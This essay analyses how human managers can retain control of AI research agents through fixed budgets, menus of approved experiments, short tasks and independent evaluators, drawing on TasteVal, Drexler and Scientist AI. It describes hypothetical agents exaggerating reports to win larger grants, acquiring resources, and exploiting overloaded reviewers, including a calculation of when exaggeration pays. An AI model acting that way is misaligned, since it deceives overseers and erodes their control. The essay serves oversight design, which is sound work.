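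Abouzaid and colleagues think the earlier stages are most of what matters in modern research. For example, Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture only because William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a way to describe how they change. Some work of this kind goes beyond normal science. An AI system that did only normal science would need less of this ability, but somebody would still have to decide which puzzles were worth solving.

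None of the six cases involves the kind of invention that Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing, which has neither a computer program to check each answer nor a large collection of old measurements to learn from. The Ginkgo experiment comes closest. GPT-5 started with little data about its own recipes, and the laboratory produced more by testing nearly 30,000 mixtures. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point about missing data, because a programme that can't simulate its tests can sometimes afford to run them. Nanotechnology tests might be far more expensive, and nobody yet knows whether an AI system could choose them well enough to make the programme affordable.

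## Which features can human managers keep, and at what cost?

Human managers can keep all four features, at least in part. Setting aims and budgets takes them little time, but approving every experiment can take a lot. Managers also depend on the AI system for information, so a system that can't change the budget itself may still be able to change the mind of the person who sets it.

### An arrangement for each feature

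Human managers can keep the planning horizon by choosing the long-term aim and giving the AI bounded tasks, such as the week-long ones described earlier. The managers of the electrolyte programme might want a battery that survives ten winters, and one week they might ask the AI which 16 mixtures would best show why cells fade in the cold. The AI would know about the ten-winter aim, but its score would depend only on that week's answer. The managers wouldn't have to think of every aim themselves. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system able to make excellent strategic decisions could instead suggest excellent options and leave the choice to people. Strategic choices are seldom so urgent that taking a few days to decide would do much harm.

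Managers can keep the budget if they fix each grant before the work starts. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal*, which tests how well AI systems choose experiments in AI research. Each system had 40 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI, and 120 hours of ordinary time, and a run ended when either ran out. They set no separate limit on how much text a model could generate while thinking. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it used the processor about 1.4 times as efficiently, and the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes no improvement, but if the effect is real, an agent with a fixed processor budget would still have a reason to want more thinking time. Managers therefore need to fix every resource that would raise the score, not just the most expensive one.

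Managers can keep actuation by limiting the agent to a menu of approved experiments or by having people carry experiments out. The electrolyte managers could approve twelve ingredients and a range of concentrations in advance, and the agent could then order any mixture within those limits without asking. A technician would make anything else, once a manager had approved it. In *TasteVal*, the model under test, called the Researcher, only describes experiments, and a second model, the Coder, writes and runs the code in place of a human. Monitoring models check the messages in both directions, and the Researcher never sees the Coder's code. This takes no human time, but the Coder now controls the machine, so managers have to restrict the Coder as well.

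Human managers can keep the coordination of people by having a laboratory head assign the work. The agent sends its analysis to the head, who decides who does what and writes the reasons and deadlines into the work orders. The head can attach the agent's handling instructions unchanged so that no technical detail is lost. The agent has to convince the head, who also knows what the other groups need, before a technician is asked to stay late for a mixture that will probably fail.

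### The path through the manager's beliefs

Grants run out, and the managers then have to decide how much to give next. They will want to know which mixtures look promising and how many cells the next stage needs. The agent knows more about both than anyone else. If the managers rely on its reports, there is again a path from the agent's decision to the money:

- report → manager's belief → next grant → results → score

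According to the path test, the agent can have an instrumental control incentive over everything along this path, including the manager's belief. Taking the budget away from the agent has shifted its incentive from controlling money to controlling what the manager believes.

In an invented example, the manager might grant 200 cells a month, plus 40 for each mixture the agent reports as promising. Every 20 cells a month yield one finding in the coming year. The agent has two promising mixtures. Reporting two gets it 280 cells a month and 14 findings, while reporting five gets it 400 cells and 20 findings. When the agent tried to impress a funder with a showy demonstration, it gave up four findings in the current year. Exaggerating in a report has no downside for the agent unless somebody notices.

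The managers could set budgets independently of the agent's reports, for example by granting 240 cells a month for three years. This removes the arrow from belief to grant, and it works whatever the agent wants. They would need to fix the end date too, because the power to stop the programme early would restore the path. But managers could then no longer move resources to where they would do the most good.

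The number of findings lost by fixing budgets depends on how good the agents' reports are. For example, four programmes might each have 240 cells a month. Three of them need 20 cells for each finding, but the fourth is going well and needs only ten. With fixed budgets they produce 60 findings in total. A manager who knew which programme was going well could move 40 cells to it from each of the others and get 66. A manager who favoured the wrong programme would get only 58. If all four agents exaggerate equally, the manager can only guess, which gives an average of 60, the same as fixed budgets.

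| How the manager divides the cells | Total findings |
|---|---|
| Equally, whatever the reports | 60 |
| More to the best programme | 66 |
| More to a weaker programme | 58 |
| More to one chosen at random | 60 on average |

In this example, fixed budgets lose 9 per cent of the findings if the reports are accurate, and none if the reports are worthless. The agents' incentive to exaggerate makes the reports less accurate, so it also reduces the share of findings that fixed budgets lose.

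Another reply is to have separate evaluators advise the manager, for example after a blind retest of samples from the full list of mixtures. This makes exaggeration much less useful. But the agent still has an incentive over the budget, because the mixtures it makes affect the retest, and the retest affects the grant. It could gain by using cells on whatever would impress the evaluator, as in the showy demonstration. That does a lot of harm if the evaluator measures something easier than what the managers want, but little otherwise.

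*TasteVal* gives this approach some support. The Researcher saw its scores on one set of data, but its final result depended on a hidden set. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model flag possible cheating, then checked the flagged cases themselves. They found no cheating in the final submissions of four leading models. They attribute this partly to careful prompt and task design, so a laboratory with less careful rules might see more cheating.

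A separate model could also judge a proposal before anyone funds it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict an experiment's score from its description and the earlier results from the same run. The models' predictions closed about half the gap between assuming no change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. A manager could use such predictions as a rough check on an agent's claims about what extra cells would achieve.

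Managers could also score the agent in a way that ignores later funding, by counting only this year's findings or using a path-specific objective. A larger grant would then add nothing to the score, but managers can't easily check that the agent pursues that score. And if the score includes the manager's opinion of the work, the agent could still win a larger grant as a by-product of seeking approval.

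Drexler proposes a way to score advice that avoids much of this. The agent proposes a plan x with a message m, and the manager accepts with probability p(x, m). The plan is worth v(x) if the manager accepts it and nothing otherwise. An agent scored on results maximises

p(x, m) × v(x)

so it benefits from any message that makes acceptance more likely. Drexler would score the agent on what the plan would achieve if the manager accepted it, which is v(x) alone. The message no longer matters. For example, a careful plan might be worth ten findings but have only an even chance of approval, while an exciting plan is worth eight and has a 90 per cent chance. The agent scored on results proposes the exciting plan, which is worth 7.2 findings on average against 5. The agent scored on Drexler's terms proposes the careful one.

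This doesn't make the agent indifferent to money, because a plan that uses 400 cells would usually achieve more than one that uses 200. The managers could instead ask for the best plan at each of several budgets and choose the budget themselves. Drexler similarly suggests that advisers offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks. Someone also has to estimate what rejected plans would have achieved, since nobody carries them out.

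Fixing budgets is the most reliable of these responses. It works even if managers don't know what the agent wants and evaluators are easily impressed. Its protection lasts only as long as the grant, so managers could make grants long and rely on independent retests when renewing them.

### Can short tasks add up to a long plan?

Dividing a programme into short tasks keeps the planning with people only if people choose the tasks themselves. An agent might end each weekly answer by suggesting a task for the next week, and a busy manager might accept each suggestion. After a year, the agent would in effect have planned the year's research, though no task lasted more than a week.

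This need not lead to power-seeking. If each copy of the agent cares only about its own week, none has a reason to steer the programme towards a distant result or to seek power in the long run, but the research may lack a consistent direction.

A long-term plan can get into the chain in several ways. An agent with long-term goals could write a plan into the shared notes in week three, and later copies might follow it because following the notes seems to be part of doing the job well. A suggested task could also be a way to acquire resources, such as drafting a proposal for a second robot, and even an agent that cared only about this week's score would have good reason to draft it well. If managers kept the versions of the agent whose suggestions had led to the best yearly results, they would be selecting for long-term planning, even if they scored every task separately.

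Carlsmith thinks building agents from more modular parts might make them safer, but he applies his conditions for power-seeking to the agent as a whole. Managers should likewise apply those conditions to a whole chain of tasks. In the payback model, extra capacity took two rounds to get and broke even after six. An agent with a one-round objective would never start such a project, but a chain of ten tasks could complete it and benefit.

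How often managers change the suggestions determines how far ahead such a chain can plan. If they change each one with probability q, a plan with k steps survives untouched with probability

(1 − q)^k

A ten-step plan has about a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding if managers change half of the suggestions, and about a 60 per cent chance if they change one in 20. The real chance is probably higher, because a capable planner could adapt to some of the changes.

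Managers should write each week's question from the data before reading the agent's suggestion. This would be better than changing suggestions at random, which would waste good ideas. They could also start each task with a fresh copy of the agent that gets the data but not the previous copy's plans. The new copy would repeat some of the old one's thinking, which would take extra computing time. Managers would also have to understand the data well enough to ask a good question, which may be the greater burden.

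### Comprehensive AI Services

Some researchers want to build AI systems that know a great deal about the world without having long-term goals in it. Drexler calls his version Comprehensive AI Services. He expected AI development to produce many systems that each perform a bounded task, including developing other systems, and that together could do anything a single, very general agent could. His example is a translation system, which benefits from knowing about medicine, law and family quarrels, but whose job ends when it has translated the text.

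Drexler applied this to medical research. In an example he took from Nate Soares, a superintelligent system given the job of curing cancer might steal resources, fill the world with robotic laboratories or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler saw no need to give one system the whole job. Different systems could develop techniques, run experiments and model biology, while people would oversee investments, tests on living subjects and clinical treatment. He expected AI to take over many management tasks too, so his proposal leaves less to people than the arrangement for the electrolyte programme does. But he didn't expect one system to do all the management, and he kept strong human oversight of investments.

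The main objection is that a single general agent might outperform a collection of services. In a LessWrong post summarising the proposal, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected this to be true for most tasks once someone could build such an agent. Some work is hard to divide because a person has to keep the whole problem in mind. Something also has to combine the services into a plan, which requires a broad understanding of the work and perhaps a long planning horizon. In a research programme, that is the manager's job. Giving it to an AI system brings back the original problem, while giving it to a person may mean that everything has to wait for them.

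*TasteVal* tested one such division, between designing experiments and coding them. Jaffe and Sherburn compared a pair of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, one as Researcher and one as Coder, with a single Opus 4.8 agent that did both jobs. The pair used its processor time 0.84 times as efficiently as the best human experts, and the single agent 0.80 times. That difference is not detectable, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the true difference could be fairly large. The pair cost $190 to run on average, compared with $101 for the single agent. Other divisions could be harder, especially where the person designing an experiment needs to see how it goes wrong.

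In 2019 Drexler described specialised systems, but the experiment's Researcher and Coder were the same general-purpose model with different instructions and permissions. Separating roles this way is much easier than building a new system, but the separation is also easier to remove. The model has the same knowledge and tendencies in every role, so if training has given it long-term goals, assigning it a narrow role won't remove them.

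### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

They argue that people could design experiments from such predictions without an agent. For example, the managers might have two equally likely theories of why cells fade in the cold. In one test, the cells would have an 80 per cent chance of fading under either theory, so the result would be uninformative. In another, they would have a 90 per cent chance of fading under the first theory and a 10 per cent chance under the second. A simple program could collect these four probabilities and pick the second test. If the cells then faded, the probability of the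 first theory would rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

Predictions can also affect what they predict. If the system forecasts that a programme will fail, managers may cut its funding and make the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or can't affect anything.

Some of the same researchers have since formalised part of the safety argument. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a "consequence-invariant" way of training, in which what happens after someone uses the predictor's answers never affects its score. The training data would also distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that the predictor treats the goals people express in writing as something to explain rather than adopt.

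They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous in their sense. They argue that serious harm would require wrong answers to many questions, coordinated in just the right way. Very few possible predictors would make such errors, and nothing in the training favours those few.

The electrolyte managers would find a system like this very useful as an evaluator. They could ask it how likely a mixture was to pass an independent retest, and it would have no incentive to exaggerate, because it would gain nothing from the grant. It could still be wrong, for instance if it had too little data about similar mixtures.

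The main objection is that to run a research programme, someone has to connect the predictor to software that picks experiments, spends money and continues for months, and that software could be an agent with all the usual incentives. By the 2026 paper's own account, its guarantees cover only the predictor and don't prevent anyone from using it inside an agent. In the proposed design, separate code that people can inspect takes any actions. Before each action, the predictor estimates how much it would raise the risk of specified harms, and the code doesn't act if the risk is too high. This check could stop an agent from disabling a safety alarm, but it could stop one from exaggerating in a grant application only if someone has listed that as a harm.

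Scientist AI is still far from replacing the agents that laboratories use. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state what the claim-labelling step must achieve, but don't provide a finished method. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop the approach in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the theory's assumptions and describes agentic extensions as a current research direction. Those extensions will show whether the predictor remains useful and safe once it is part of an agent.

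### What does it cost to leave decisions to people?

Letting people choose every experiment already has a large downside, at least in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford for eight tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. At least two experts attempted each task with the same processor budget and Coder as the AI systems, and the best attempt set the standard.

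Claude Opus 5.5 typically needed less than half the processor time of the best expert attempts to reach the same score (2.3 times the efficiency, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because experts' time is expensive. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a programme that required people to choose every experiment would quickly lose more efficiency. But the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments, and a manager who chose from an AI's suggestions would probably lose much less.

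Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts without a manager's powers. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and fixed the processor budget, the Coder ran the experiments, and there were no staff to direct. The experiment shows that an AI system can be extremely useful without these powers, though it doesn't show how much better Opus 5.5 would have done with a larger budget or the freedom to pick its own problems.

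Managers also seem to add value by deciding how to measure success, which someone has to do in real research. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring method from four of the tasks, so the models had to guess what would count. This roughly halved the models' efficiency. Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54, and Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts they were compared with had always known the scoring method. If the effect is real, a clear measure of success helps these models about as much as doubling their processor time.

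People may also be better at judging whether a result is real or due to chance. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In the battery laboratory, such a model might report a better electrolyte because of one unusually good cell.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify the experts' submissions and 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the experts combined existing methods, and a few modified one. *TasteVal* is therefore a fair test of normal science, but it gives little idea of how much is lost by leaving people in charge when a field needs a new approach.

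Nobody has a similar figure for the choice of long-term aims. *TasteVal* starts after someone has chosen the problem. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes a little closer. It tests whether a model prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time, even though it had looked for pairs on which people agree. If experts often disagree about which of two projects is better, it is hard to say how much a programme loses when people make that choice. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who could all be wrong about which project would succeed.

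### When does approval become a formality?

An approval is a formality if the manager would have given it regardless of what the request contained. This becomes more likely as the number of requests grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

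The number of changes proposed at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and most of the extra work got less of it.

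Automated reviews filled much of the gap, rising from about 19 to 84 per cent of changes. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, because developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and have no comments. But these measures would miss defects that build up slowly, as well as a request that worked perfectly but gave an agent more access than it needed.

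A small calculation shows when this matters for an agent's incentives. An agent gains G from an exaggerated request that succeeds and loses L if the manager catches it. Exaggerating is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below

G/(G + L)

If the agent would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by getting away with it, this threshold is 20 per cent. Suppose a manager can examine 20 requests a week properly, picks them at random and spots 80 per cent of the exaggerations among them. With 40 requests a week, the chance of catching any one exaggeration is 40 per cent, and the agent does better by being honest. With 80 requests, the chance falls to 20 per cent, and with more than 80 the agent does better by exaggerating, even though the manager is working as hard as before.

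Managers could measure how well review works by planting flawed requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. They could also stop choosing requests for review at random. Software could approve any mixture within the agreed menu, leaving people time to examine purchases, new instruments and anything that would enlarge the agent's budget.

Drexler distinguishes taking part in each step of AI research, which necessarily slows the work, from setting its objectives and monitoring it for danger, which need not. He was discussing basic AI research and left out applications that act directly on the world, but the distinction is also useful in a laboratory. Fixing the electrolyte programme's budget once a year does not delay the work. If every batch had to wait a day for approval, each six-day test would become a seven-day cycle, and the robot would test about 206 cells a month instead of 240.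 Competition between laboratories would make even this 14 per cent loss hard to accept, so managers have good reason to approve a menu in advance.

The burden of approval depends mostly on how fast the experiments run. The battery robot fills its 48 channels about five times a month, so a manager who approved every batch would make about five decisions a month. The GPT-5 and Ginkgo project ran about 80 plates a month, which one person could probably check with software. But in the enzyme search, if each of Anthropic's 950 agents had asked for one approval an hour, they would have sent about 20,000 requests in 21 hours. A person who spent five minutes on each request would need most of a working year to read them all.
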